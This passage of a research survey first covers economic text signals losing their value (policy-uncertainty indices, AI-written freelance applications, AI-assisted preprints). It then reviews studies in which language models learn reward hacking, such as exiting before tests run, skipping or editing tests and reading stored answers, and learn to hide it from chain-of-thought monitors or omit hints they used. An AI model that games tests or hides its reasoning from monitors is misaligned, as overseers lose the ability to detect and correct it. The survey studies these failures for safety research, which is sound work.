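But Pastor and Veronesi had no separate measure of how precise the signals were, and inferred low precision from the same gap they wanted to explain. They report that the correlation between the two series was 48% from 2000 onwards but only 16% in the 12 months to April 2017. Twelve months is a short sample, and if the true correlation were still 48% and the months were independent, it would show 16% or less about one time in seven. The gap in levels is stronger evidence, because the ratio of the index to the VIX more than doubled after the election and was higher than at any time since 2000.

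The gap may have other causes. Using American and British data, Białkowski, Dang and Wei (2022), in *High policy uncertainty and low implied market volatility*, found that the link between policy uncertainty and market volatility was weaker when political signals were poor, but also when investors disagreed more and when share prices were doing exceptionally well. Martorana and Mistak (2025), in *Financial market volatility and economic policy uncertainty*, rebuilt the index for Germany from 1.9 million news articles and found a similar pattern when share prices were rising. These findings are statistical associations, and several of these factors could have acted together in 2017.

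#### The two series since 2017

The gap narrowed for a while and then became much wider. In *Market calm, policy noise, and the risk of volatility repricing*, a paper from the investment firm State Street, Thiagarajan, Im and Parab (2026) estimated that a 10% rise in the newspaper index went with a rise of about 5% in the VIX between January 2000 and October 2016. They divided the actual VIX in later periods by the level this relationship would predict. The ratio was 0.74 in the four years after the 2016 election, 0.84 in the next four and 0.51 from November 2024. In the last period the newspaper index averaged 340, which would imply a VIX of 37, but the actual average was 19.

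They call this figure a "precision ratio", but anything that lowers the VIX or raises the newspaper index will lower it. The index also averaged only 100 before the 2016 election, so the prediction of 37 extends the old relationship well beyond the data behind it, where extremal failure is plausible.

Journalists may also have come to use words like "uncertainty" more freely. The IMF's *Uncertainty about Uncertainty* (2025) lists changes in language and bias in the choice of newspapers among the weaknesses of such indices. Changes in language alone are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the index would have to be almost four times too high for the old relationship to still hold. Thiagarajan and colleagues got similar ratios when they allowed for a second index, which counts articles about stock-market volatility. But that index comes from the same newspapers, so it may share some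 of the faults.

Pastor and Veronesi had predicted that the newspaper index would be high the next time the VIX rose sharply. That happened in April 2025, when the US government announced new tariffs and share prices fell. Martorana and Mistak say the jump in volatility brought the two series back into line. According to the IMF article, the VIX was at 32 that month, which was not a large spike by past standards, although the US newspaper index reached a record that year. The prediction was also easy to satisfy, because the index had been high for months and a jump in the VIX at any point would have fitted.

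The gap soon reopened. The newspaper index was between 290 and 387 every month from September 2025 to January 2026, according to the *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index* series on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data site. In May 2026, the VIX was around 17 despite a military conflict between the United States and Iran.

An outside check on a text-derived signal is useful only if the reader knows what else moves that check. The VIX, for example, can also jump for reasons that have little to do with government policy. On November 20, 2026, it passed 30 as investors worried about the returns on artificial intelligence, according to EconoTimes' *VIX Rises Above 30 as AI Investment Concerns Hit U.S. Tech Stocks* (2026). International Business Times' *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Just Made History* (2026) reported on December 3 that the index went on to reach 40 before dropping below 19 within six trading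 sessions.

### Job applications that anyone can write

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies about 61,000 small coding jobs that employers posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. The jobs drew 2.7 million applications, each with a short letter and a price. The paper compares applications from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with later ones.

To measure how well a letter fitted the job, they had a language model answer nine questions about it, with a score of 0, 1 or 2 for each. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the post and understood how complex the task was. The other four were about skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The overall score is

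$$s = \tfrac{18}{28}\,(2T + G)$$

where T is the total for tailoring (0 to 10) and G is the total for general quality (0 to 8). T is set to zero if the letter is almost identical to another one by the same worker. A fluent letter that says nothing about the job can therefore score at most 5.1, which was about the average before ChatGPT. On a small sample, the language model's scores differed from a human reader's by no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

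Galdin and Silbert used a fixed set of questions, which avoids a problem with training a program to recognise successful letters. The program would have learned what worked before ChatGPT, which might not be what worked afterwards.

| | Before ChatGPT | After late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (out of 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
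| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point, among hired workers | +1.7 percentage points | None |

The last row is the most direct evidence of decoupling, because it compares the letter with how the job turned out. The later figure comes from only 1,659 hires, but that is enough to rule out a relationship as strong as the earlier one. The scores were more spread out than before, so the letters had not all become alike, but employers could no longer tell from the differences who would do the job well.

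The platform's click records help to explain why. Before ChatGPT, applicants took an average of a minute and a half between opening a job post and applying. Those who took longer wrote better-tailored letters, and individual workers also wrote better-tailored letters when they took longer than usual. Time spent also predicted a five-star result, almost as strongly after ChatGPT as before. But among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. Spence's kind of signal works only if better workers can produce it with less effort than others. Careful applicants were still better workers, but a good letter no longer took them less effort.

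This before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing becoming easier. Average applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, a larger share came from newcomers, and language models changed coding work itself. Still, the timing suggests that AI played a part. Before ChatGPT, applicants who scored three points higher were 30–40% more likely to be hired. This advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release, and fell to about 10% after the platform introduced its own tool in April 2023.

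#### The effect on who gets hired

Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of hiring to data from before ChatGPT, inferring each worker's ability from the price they asked and the time they spent. When they simulated the same market without letters, workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

In the simulation, employers have to rely more on price, and workers with higher ability tend to charge more because taking on the job costs them more. Employers can't make up for the missing letters with reputation and other visible characteristics, which explain only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability.

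The 19% and 14% changes were simulated, not observed on the platform. The simulation isolates the effect of losing the signal because it holds everything else constant. But its result depends on the model's assumptions about why workers and employers behave as they do, and it describes a case where letters lose all their information.

#### Who had access to the tool

Cui and colleagues come closer to a controlled experiment, because only workers on certain membership plans could use the platform's tool. They measured tailoring by the keywords that a letter shared with the job post, giving more weight to rarer words. In a difference-in-differences comparison, access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations. Many workers with access seldom used the tool, so the estimated effect of using it was larger, at 1.31 standard deviations.

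This is good evidence that the tool caused letters to become more tailored. The main complication is that OpenAI released GPT-4 a month before the platform launched its tool. Cui and colleagues assume that any difference in GPT-4's effect on the two groups had levelled off by the time the tool launched. The result holds under moderate departures from the usual assumption of parallel trends.

Workers whose earlier letters were the least tailored gained the most from access to the tool. The effect of access was smaller by about half its average size for each standard deviation of better tailoring in a worker's earlier letters. The tool therefore narrowed the differences that employers had been relying on.

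The evidence that the tool caused the 52% fall in the link between tailoring and callbacks is weaker, because all employers were receiving AI-written letters and there was no unaffected group for comparison. The link weakened by 36% for letters written without the tool and by 70% for those written with it, which suggests that employers could sometimes recognise the AI-written ones. It also weakened more among employers who had hired on the platform before (51%) than among other employers (29%). The experienced employers may have been quicker to notice that good letters had become common.

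Employers began to give more weight to a worker's reputation on the platform, which was harder to produce with one click. The link between reputation and callbacks became 22% stronger, which could make it harder for able newcomers to get started.

Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, job completion or wages in the five months after the tool's launch. This is consistent with the simulated change in who gets hired, because total hiring fell by only 1.5% in the simulation. The simulated 5% fall in wages should have been easier to detect, but the real letters, unlike the simulated ones, had not lost all their value.

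### Scientific papers

Academic readers have sometimes taken complex, polished writing as a sign of careful research. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether that sign is still reliable. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted to three online archives between January 2018 and June 2024.

To find papers written with AI, the researchers compared word frequencies in abstracts from before 2023 with those in versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. They classified newer abstracts as AI-assisted if they looked more like the rewritten versions than the originals. They measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a stand-in for quality.

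Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI assistance, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Promotional language showed the same reversal. Kusumegi and colleagues also found it in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference. These scores are a useful check because many of the archived papers were recent and might still have been awaiting a publication decision.

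Kusumegi and colleagues say that their design doesn't identify a cause. Researchers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have differed in other ways. The detection method also misses people who edit the AI's text heavily, so the papers it catches may come disproportionately from less careful authors. Within that group, very complex prose might be a sign that nobody revised the draft. An editor could then still learn something about a paper from its complexity, but would have to know that AI had helped to write it.

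Editors usually don't know that, so they can't tell whether a paper's complex writing is a good sign or a bad one. They also have more papers to read. After researchers began using AI, they posted more papers than similar colleagues who didn't, by 36% in the archive for physics, mathematics and related fields, 53% in biology and 60% in the social sciences. The same cautions about cause apply to these figures.

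### Telling gaming from other causes

Some of the freelancers used the AI tool to appear interested in job posts they hadn't read, which improved their letters without making them better candidates. Others may have read the post carefully and used the tool to save time. The resulting letters could be identical, and both kinds would make tailoring less useful to employers. Text that takes little effort to write can therefore stop tracking reality whether or not the writers intend to mislead, and it's impossible to tell from the letters alone how many of them did.

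Evidence about who changed their text, and which parts they changed, is more useful. In company filings, the contrast between the LM and Harvard word lists suggested gaming rather than a general drift in language. Google Flu Trends probably failed because the search engine changed, and the people searching had nothing to gain from a higher flu estimate.

Timing is a weaker guide to why a signal failed. Wording changed more in one group than in another both after the LM dictionary was published and after Freelancer.com launched its tool. But managers could learn from the dictionary which words to avoid, whereas the tool made writing easier for people who already knew that employers liked tailored letters.

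A clean test of gaming would change the reward for the wording but not the effort of writing or the reader's method. No employer or regulator has run such a test in the cases above. It is much easier to run with language models, because a researcher can train two copies of the same model on the same tasks and reward the wording of the reasoning in only one.

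## Training experiments on language models' written reasoning

A language model trained to solve programming tasks often learns to cheat on the tests, and its reasoning usually reveals this. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tried to discourage cheating by penalising the passages that revealed it. The model cheated less than one trained without the penalty, but a monitor reading its reasoning caught almost none of the cheating that remained. Later experiments found that misbehaviour also became harder to detect from the reasoning when researchers penalised only the model's answers, and sometimes when they rewarded only success at the task.

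### How a sentence can disappear while the act remains

Many of these experiments use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the model attempts each task several times. The algorithm compares the reward for each attempt, R, with the average for the group of G attempts:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

If A is positive, the algorithm makes that attempt more likely in future, and if A is negative, less likely. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, write the direction of the update, in simplified form, as

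$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_{i,t} \mid z_{i,<t},\, q)\Big]$$

Here π is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to token t of attempt i after the prompt q and the tokens before it. The tokens z include both the reasoning and the answer, and the same A multiplies all of them. A sentence in the reasoning therefore gets credit or blame for the reward even if it had no effect on the answer.

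Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard programming task. An attempt earns 1 point if it passes the tests. In a second version of the training, an attempt also loses 1 point if its reasoning reveals cheating.

| Kind of attempt | Number | A, tests only | A, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats, and the reasoning reveals it | 4 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Cheats, and the reasoning doesn't reveal it | 1 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
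| Genuine solution that passes | 1 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Genuine attempt that fails | 2 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

Without the penalty, the sentence that reveals the cheating becomes more common because it tends to accompany success. With the penalty, genuine solutions and cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention both become more common. Which one dominates depends on how often the model already produces each and how easily it can produce them on other tasks. Unmentioned cheating is more likely to do so when the tasks are too hard to solve honestly.

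This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as the model cheats in some attempts without writing the sentence. Random variation between attempts can produce such attempts.

### The founding experiment

Baker and colleagues first measured how much seeing a model's reasoning helps a monitor catch cheating. OpenAI was training its most advanced model at the time, a relative of o1 and o3-mini, to add features to software so that it would pass a set of tests. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model. During training, the stronger model learned two ways of cheating that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. The researchers could find both afterwards with simple text searches, which let them check what the monitor had missed.

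| What the monitor saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both together | Alarms that involved one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Reading the reasoning cut the share of cases the monitor missed from 40% to 5%. The last column isn't a true measure of false alarms, because the monitor was looking for any kind of cheating and some of the other alarms were correct. The text searches also covered only two known tricks. Baker and colleagues had found few hacks that the monitor missed, but had not yet looked for them systematically.

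To test the effect of a penalty, the researchers used a less advanced model and made cheating easy to detect. The model could edit the tests, although they had instructed it not to. They counted an attempt as cheating if the software passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the model's edits to the tests. This time the monitor saw only the model's reasoning.

Without a penalty, cheating became steadily more common, and by halfway through training the monitor caught nearly all of it. Detection improved because the reasoning described cheating more openly, as in the "tests only" column of the eight-attempt example, and not because the monitor had changed.

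The researchers then trained the model to pass the tests without setting off the monitor. Throughout training, this version produced more genuine solutions than the unpenalised one. It cheated less, but still at what Baker and colleagues call a significant rate. The share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero, and they named this hidden cheating obfuscated reward hacking.

Suppose the unpenalised model cheats in 40 of 100 attempts, and the monitor catches 38 of those 40. The penalised model cheats in 20 of 100, and the monitor catches none. Cheating has halved, but undetected cheating has risen from 2 attempts to 20. A developer who relied on the monitor would think cheating had fallen from 38% to zero.

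#### The gain under light pressure

Baker and colleagues compared the penalised model with an unpenalised model whose attempts were filtered by the same monitor. The filtered model kept trying, up to 32 times, until the monitor accepted an attempt. At first, the penalised model produced more genuine solutions than the filtered model and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, the penalised model's cheating began to rise quickly, while the filtered model's stayed low.

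A developer could in principle stop at that point and keep the gain, but Baker and colleagues could see the turning point only because they had a separate test for cheating, which developers usually lack for more complicated tasks. They therefore recommend not putting strong pressure on the reasoning, even if this makes the model slightly less capable or more expensive to run. OpenAI later built a suite of 13 evaluations to measure monitorability more widely.

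The cheating in this experiment was simple. A model can change a test without planning much in writing, and a monitor given the edited files might well have caught the change. More complicated cheating may be harder without a written plan, though Baker and colleagues expect models to get better at cheating without one.

Weaker pressures might have similar effects. If developers fix only the loopholes their monitor finds, the remaining ones are those that models exploit without saying so. Baker and colleagues did this but found no evidence that it had affected the reasoning. Users can also create pressure if they see a summary of the reasoning before choosing between answers. Developers can also grade the reasoning by accident, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes.

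### Penalising only the output

Drori, Marks and colleagues showed in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) that training can still obfuscate a model's reasoning when it penalises only bad outputs, which is the obvious response to Baker and colleagues' result. This happens through two mechanisms.

The first arises because the same parameters produce both the model's reasoning and its outputs. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may make everything it writes look safe, including its reasoning.

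The second comes from the order of the text. The output follows the reasoning and depends on it, so safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking outputs. Suppose the final explanation mentions cheating 60% of the time when the reasoning does, and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If training deducts 1 point whenever the explanation mentions cheating, the average deduction is 0.6 points when the reasoning mentions it and 0.2 when it doesn't. Training then favours reasoning that doesn't mention cheating, even though the penalty applies only to the explanation.

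*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, an earlier study by lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), illustrates the effect in a model with 4 billion parameters. In one puzzle, the model had to work out which objects would set off a detector and then explain its answer. When the researchers penalised the word "detector" in the explanation, it became rarer in the reasoning too, and in some runs it disappeared. That alone isn't a serious loss, because the model could still describe the puzzle in other words.

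Their second task was closer to real cheating. The model had to submit an answer to a checking program, but the researchers had altered the stored answer so that an honest solution always failed. To succeed, the model had to read the stored answer or change the program. The program stored the answer under the name "ground truth", and the researchers penalised the model for using that phrase in its explanations. The phrase almost vanished from the reasoning, but the model kept cheating just as successfully.

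They also used a second language model, instead of a banned phrase, to judge whether the explanations revealed that the first model was reading the checker's code. By this judge's standard, the reasoning again became less revealing, and the success rate was 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty. At least some of the lost performance was temporary, since in a run four times as long the model succeeded 87% of the time, slightly more often than in the shorter runs, even though its reasoning became less revealing still.

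#### Two ways to reduce the spillover

To avoid sharing parameters, lukemarks and colleagues used separate models for the reasoning and the output, so that training the output model could not directly change the reasoning model. The results were mixed. In the task with the checking program, the penalised phrase became more common in the reasoning in only 5 of 10 runs. This is not surprising, because separate parameters don't remove the second mechanism. If the reasoning model gets a higher reward when the other model's output looks safe, training still favours reasoning that leads to such outputs.

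The GRPO formula suggests a way to address that mechanism as well. The algorithm could apply the penalty only to the output tokens and reward the reasoning tokens only for success at the task. Safer outputs would then no longer reinforce the silent reasoning that precedes them.

"Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought" introduces a mitigation for each mechanism and reports that these mitigations achieve a "Pareto improvement" over regular training in monitorability and task performance, meaning that a developer can improve one without reducing the other. The tradeoff between capability and readability is therefore less strict than Baker and colleagues' results suggested. However, the reasoning could still be less informative than it was before the penalty.

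### Rewards that conflict and rewards that don't

Penalties on reasoning do not always make it less informative. Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and Shah (2026) proposed a framework for predicting when they will. It divides the total reward into two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{out}} + R_{\text{CoT}}$$

The first part depends only on the output, such as whether the code passes its tests, and the second only on the reasoning text. Kaufmann and colleagues assume that the reasoning starts out transparent, since current models tend to write out the important steps of hard problems in ordinary language. The question is then whether reasoning that scores well on the second part can still describe the computation that scores well on the first.

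| Relation between the two rewards | Example | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Penalising any mention of cheating when cheating is what passes the tests | Falls |
| Orthogonal | Rewarding reasoning written entirely in capital letters | Doesn't change |
| Aligned | Rewarding sound steps and penalising flawed ones | Rises |

A model can still describe its cheating in capital letters, so the second reward gives it no reason to leave anything out. In the third case, writing better reasoning also helps the model reach a better answer.

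Kaufmann and colleagues tested the framework in two environments. In the first, the model tracked a series of coin flips, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. A penalty on length was in conflict with this task because it pushed the model to abbreviate until a reader could no longer tell what the reasoning was about. In the second, the model inserted a backdoor, or hidden weakness, into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor.

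Monitorability fell under conflicting rewards in both environments but stayed high under orthogonal and aligned rewards. These results support the framework's main warning, but they are weaker evidence that aligned rewards improve monitorability, since reasoning that starts out clear has little room to improve.

Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to learn than the other kinds. Some earlier experiments may therefore have shown no obfuscation because the training pressure was too weak or too brief.

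#### The same penalty in different environments

A penalty for writing about cheating conflicts with the task when the tests have a loophole that the model can exploit more easily than it can solve the problem. If cheating on the tests is impossible, the model can avoid the penalty without doing any worse on the task.

This may explain both parts of Baker and colleagues' result. When the model could solve a task honestly, writing out a genuine solution passed both the tests and the monitor, so the penalty steered the model towards real work. The model had to hide its cheating to pass both on tasks where it couldn't pass the tests honestly. Training on a mix of the two kinds of task can therefore increase both genuine solutions and obfuscation.

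It also limits how useful the framework is in practice. To classify a penalty before training, a developer has to know whether the environment contains a loophole, but the monitor is there partly to find loopholes the developer doesn't know about.

### Losing information with no penalty at all

Anwar and colleagues found that reasoning can become less informative even when the reward depends only on the task. They trained 7-billion-parameter models in three environments, each with a shortcut that earned full marks. The first was the programming exercise in which code can store the two expected answers. In the second, the model answered hard mathematics questions, and the scoring program accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In the third, the model translated theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Any valid Lean earned full marks, even a trivial statement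 unrelated to the theorem.

| Environment | Task reward only | Penalty from a monitor added | Reward for informative reasoning also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No sharp loss of monitor accuracy | Less cheating for about 400 steps, then a return to cheating that the monitor misses | Cheating disappears during training |
| Mathematics | Monitor accuracy drops sharply | Monitor accuracy drops further | Cheating never becomes established |
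| Lean translation | Monitor accuracy drops sharply | Monitor accuracy drops further | Cheating falls but continues |

In mathematics and Lean, the models trained on task reward alone wrote what looked like genuine reasoning, often with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that used the shortcut. The mutual information between reasoning and output fell along with the monitor's accuracy, so the monitor did worse at least partly because the text contained less information about the output.

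Anwar and colleagues had another language model score the reasoning for legibility (how easily a person could follow it) and coverage (how completely it set out the steps to the answer). Legibility was close to the maximum of 4 under every reward. Adding the monitor's penalty raised coverage from 0.8 to 1.7 in programming and from 2.1 to 3.3 in mathematics, even though the monitor became less accurate. A developer who judged the reasoning by how complete it looked would have thought the penalty had improved it.

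#### A reward for informative reasoning

The extra reward in the last column of the table measures how much an attempt's reasoning helps to predict its own output. For each prompt, the model writes 16 pieces of reasoning. The training program compares how likely the output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after all 16:

$$\hat{I}_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log\Big(\tfrac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(o_i \mid z_k, x)\Big)$$

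Here x is the prompt, z the reasoning and o the output. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and an average of 0.2 across all 16 pieces of reasoning, the estimate is log 4, or about 1.4. If the 16 pieces are interchangeable, the two probabilities are equal and the estimate is zero. Nobody has to label attempts as cheating, so developers could use this reward against forms of cheating they haven't thought of.

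Reasoning that helps predict a model's output may still not reveal cheating, however. It could disclose which variable names a program will use without disclosing that the program stores the test answers. A model might also raise its score by copying its answer into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested this by telling the language model GPT-OSS-120B in its prompt that the scoring favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of attempts that stated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%.

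A judge found explicit attempts to exploit the scoring in only about 1% of cases, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models rarely game this reward. But the average estimate was 26% higher with the informative prompt (0.064 versus 0.051). This suggests that models write differently when the prompt explains how the measure works, though repeating the answer may be harmless or even make the text clearer for a reader.

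#### Larger models and wrong rewards

Yan and Hewitt found that models of 20, 30 and 120 billion parameters rarely revealed cheating in their reasoning. They trained each model twice on each of three tasks, once with the correct reward and once with a wrong one. One wrong reward favoured answers longer than the stated limit. Another favoured giving higher scores to text by Google's Gemini models than to equally good text by Anthropic's Claude models. The third favoured code that passed some tests but failed others. The rewards did not depend on the reasoning.

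With the wrong rewards, the models produced the unwanted behaviour in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% when the rewards were correct. A monitor that saw the task and the reasoning flagged only 18% of these attempts. In the length task, for example, the model mostly reasoned about how to stay within the limit, then wrote an answer up to three times the limit. In some of the coding runs, the reasoning shrank to short phrases that revealed nothing.

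Yan and Hewitt think this happens because models reason about their instructions, while the reward changes what they do. To test this, they added a description of the wrong reward to half of the attempts during training, then removed it when the model learned from those attempts. The models began to mention the reward in their reasoning, and the monitor flagged 85% of cases. But the monitor also raised more false alarms about models trained on correct rewards, especially when the task was comparing texts by Gemini and Claude.

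#### An experiment in which monitorability rose

Ordinary training can also make reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics, code, science and instruction-following, rewarding only correct answers and proper format. They measured monitorability by multiplying the share of relevant cases that a monitor flags by the share of other cases that it clears. For example, flagging 80% of relevant cases and clearing 90% of the others would give a score of 0.72.

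During the first 300 steps, the best score was between 0.06 and 0.17 above the starting level, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, further changes ranged from a fall of 0.04 to a rise of 0.09. Taking the best of several checkpoints exaggerates the early gains somewhat, because a checkpoint can score highest partly by luck. The largest early gains came from data that included instruction-following. Training the larger model only on science questions reduced monitorability slightly on science and considerably on code.

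### Whether the framework explains the differences

The framework fits Baker and colleagues' experiment well, but it needs an extension to cover the others. When developers penalise only outputs, the reward has no explicit term for the reasoning that could conflict with the task reward. "Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought" shows that the penalty can still affect the reasoning. To predict its effect, a developer has to consider all the pressures on the reasoning text, including unintended ones.

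UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found such a pressure in *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (2026). A KL penalty discourages a model from moving too far from an earlier version of itself, and developers use it partly to keep the text readable. In effect, it gives each token an extra reward of

$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

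where the fraction compares the new model's probability for the token with the old model's, and β sets the strength. If the old model rarely wrote about cheating, a new one that does so often pays for the change.

UK AISI trained models with 32 billion parameters on programming problems that they could solve less than 2% of the time. The prompt described several ways to cheat and asked the model not to use them. The models learned to cheat with or without the KL penalty. Reasoning was considered unfaithful if it did not match the output. In three runs of one model, Olmo, the reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty. In a single comparison using another model, Qwen, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly all of it was unfaithful with the penalty. The KL penalty made up only about 2–3% of the quantity that training minimised.

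Applying the KL penalty only to the output roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning text caused part of the problem. But a hidden KL penalty can't explain every loss under task reward alone. The training objective that Yan and Hewitt describe has no KL term, and Qwen's reasoning was mostly unfaithful even without one.

These cases are also alike in that the model could cheat without working out the method in writing. Kaufmann and colleagues mainly consider reasoning that the task requires. Producing an overlong answer or a negative number doesn't require written planning, so the reasoning can discuss something else without reducing the reward. UK AISI adds to the framework the question of whether the model has to reason about a cheat to find it. If it does, the reward for cheating also reinforces the revealing text and should outweigh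 the KL penalty. If it doesn't, mentioning the cheat adds no reward, and even a weak pressure can change the reasoning.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that a monitor can fail even when the model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. In all earlier demonstrations of such failures, the model could reach the answer without the reasoning. The new failures occurred at intermediate levels of necessity, which suggests that monitoring depends on how much of the work the model does in the text, and on which part.

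The gains that Xiong and colleagues found may conflict less with the other results than it seems. Most of their tests add a hint to the prompt and check whether a monitor can detect from the reasoning that the hint affected the answer. Yan and Hewitt point out that a monitor can do well on such tests by checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Their own models learned to cheat from the reward, and nothing in the prompt revealed the cheating. Xiong and colleagues also found that monitorability rose as the models paid more attention to the prompt, even though the models didn't rely more on their reasoning. More attention to the prompt could make a model more likely to mention a hint but no more likely to mention a loophole in the reward.

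### What small models and artificial tasks can show

Rohin Shah, one of the four researchers behind the framework, objected that in the experiments by lukemarks and colleagues, the cheating required little or no reasoning, each experiment used a single task, and honest solutions never earned a reward. He also objected that the penalty judged only the model's explanation, not the command it ran, which came close to penalising the reasoning itself. Such experiments can show that output penalties can suppress reasoning, but not how often this happens when most tasks have honest solutions and the penalty also covers the model's actions.

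Most of the other experiments also encouraged cheating. Anwar and colleagues first trained their programming model on examples of cheating and gave the mathematics model hints about negative answers. UK AISI described the loopholes in the prompt. The amount of cheating in these studies is therefore a poor guide to how much to expect elsewhere. The differences between reward conditions are more informative, because the conditions being compared start with the same model and the same encouragement.

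Tomek Korbak, who led *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, said he would expect less spillover from outputs to reasoning in larger models and models with more reasoning training. He also noted that a model can learn to avoid a single word by making it less likely everywhere, which wouldn't work for more complicated obfuscation. The experiment with a judge partly addresses the second point, but it used the same small model.

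Yan and Hewitt's results show that size alone doesn't solve the problem of wrong rewards. They compared two models from the same family, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the larger one was not consistently easier to monitor. But they trained the models for only 120 to 800 steps and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The results for coding also varied so much between runs that the average describes few of them well. In some runs the reasoning included a draft of the faulty code, which the monitor could check, while in others it shrank to a few words.

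More realistic tasks could change the results in either direction. Complicated cheats may take more written steps, but more capable models can do more without writing anything down. UK AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini tasks with known loopholes to see whether the models could find the loopholes without written reasoning. They almost always could, although UK AISI notes that safety training would usually stop the models from using them.

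Making reasoning more faithful may also make models misbehave more in other situations. UK AISI found that a small penalty for mismatches between reasoning and output made nearly all the reasoning faithful, but the model kept cheating. Models that cheated openly misbehaved about three times as often on separate tests as models whose reasoning hid the cheating. This may be because a model that repeatedly writes out its plans to cheat learns a more general lesson than one that has only memorised a trick.

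## Tests of how much the reasoning text reveals

The models in most of these training experiments could cheat without working anything out in writing. Reading a model's reasoning should reveal more on tasks that the model can't do without writing out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues argue that on such tasks the text serves as the model's working memory. The text is then part of the computation as well as a report on it, so a model that left a step out of the text would probably get the answer wrong.

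Tests on finished models mostly support this argument when the reasoning takes many steps. They also show that a monitor may need to detect things that don't take many steps.

### Why hard tasks need written reasoning

A transformer produces each token in one pass through its layers. Suppose each pass has room for 30 dependent steps, where each step needs the result of the one before. The model can do a 20-step calculation in a single pass and go straight to the answer, but a 300-step calculation takes at least ten passes.

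The model can use its activations from earlier passes, but each layer receives only what lower layers computed, so this doesn't lengthen the chain. In this example, the model therefore has to pass an intermediate result through the text at least nine times.

That much follows from the design of the transformer, but a person might still not understand what the model writes, because a model could in principle use words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they learn from human text and tend to keep using language as people do. They warn that much more reinforcement learning could weaken this tendency.

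The argument also covers only the steps that the task requires. A model that sabotages a complicated program may have to write out how the program works, but the decision to sabotage it might take few enough steps to fit in a single pass. Some harmful acts, such as deleting a database that the model already has permission to delete, need hardly any reasoning. As models learn to do more in each pass, fewer tasks will require written reasoning.

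Models also write out a good deal of reasoning that they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from this tendency and how much from models needing to write out their reasoning.

### Hints that models used but didn't mention

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested how often a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. Researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint in the prompt. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. Another put the answer in made-up metadata, and a third told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. If the model used the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. They could compare the reasoning with a known influence because they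 had added the hint themselves.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in only 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek's R1 in only 39%. For the more worrying kinds of hint, such as the one about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

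Anthropic then trained an earlier version of Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only the results. The model began to mention hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up reasons why the wrong answer was right.

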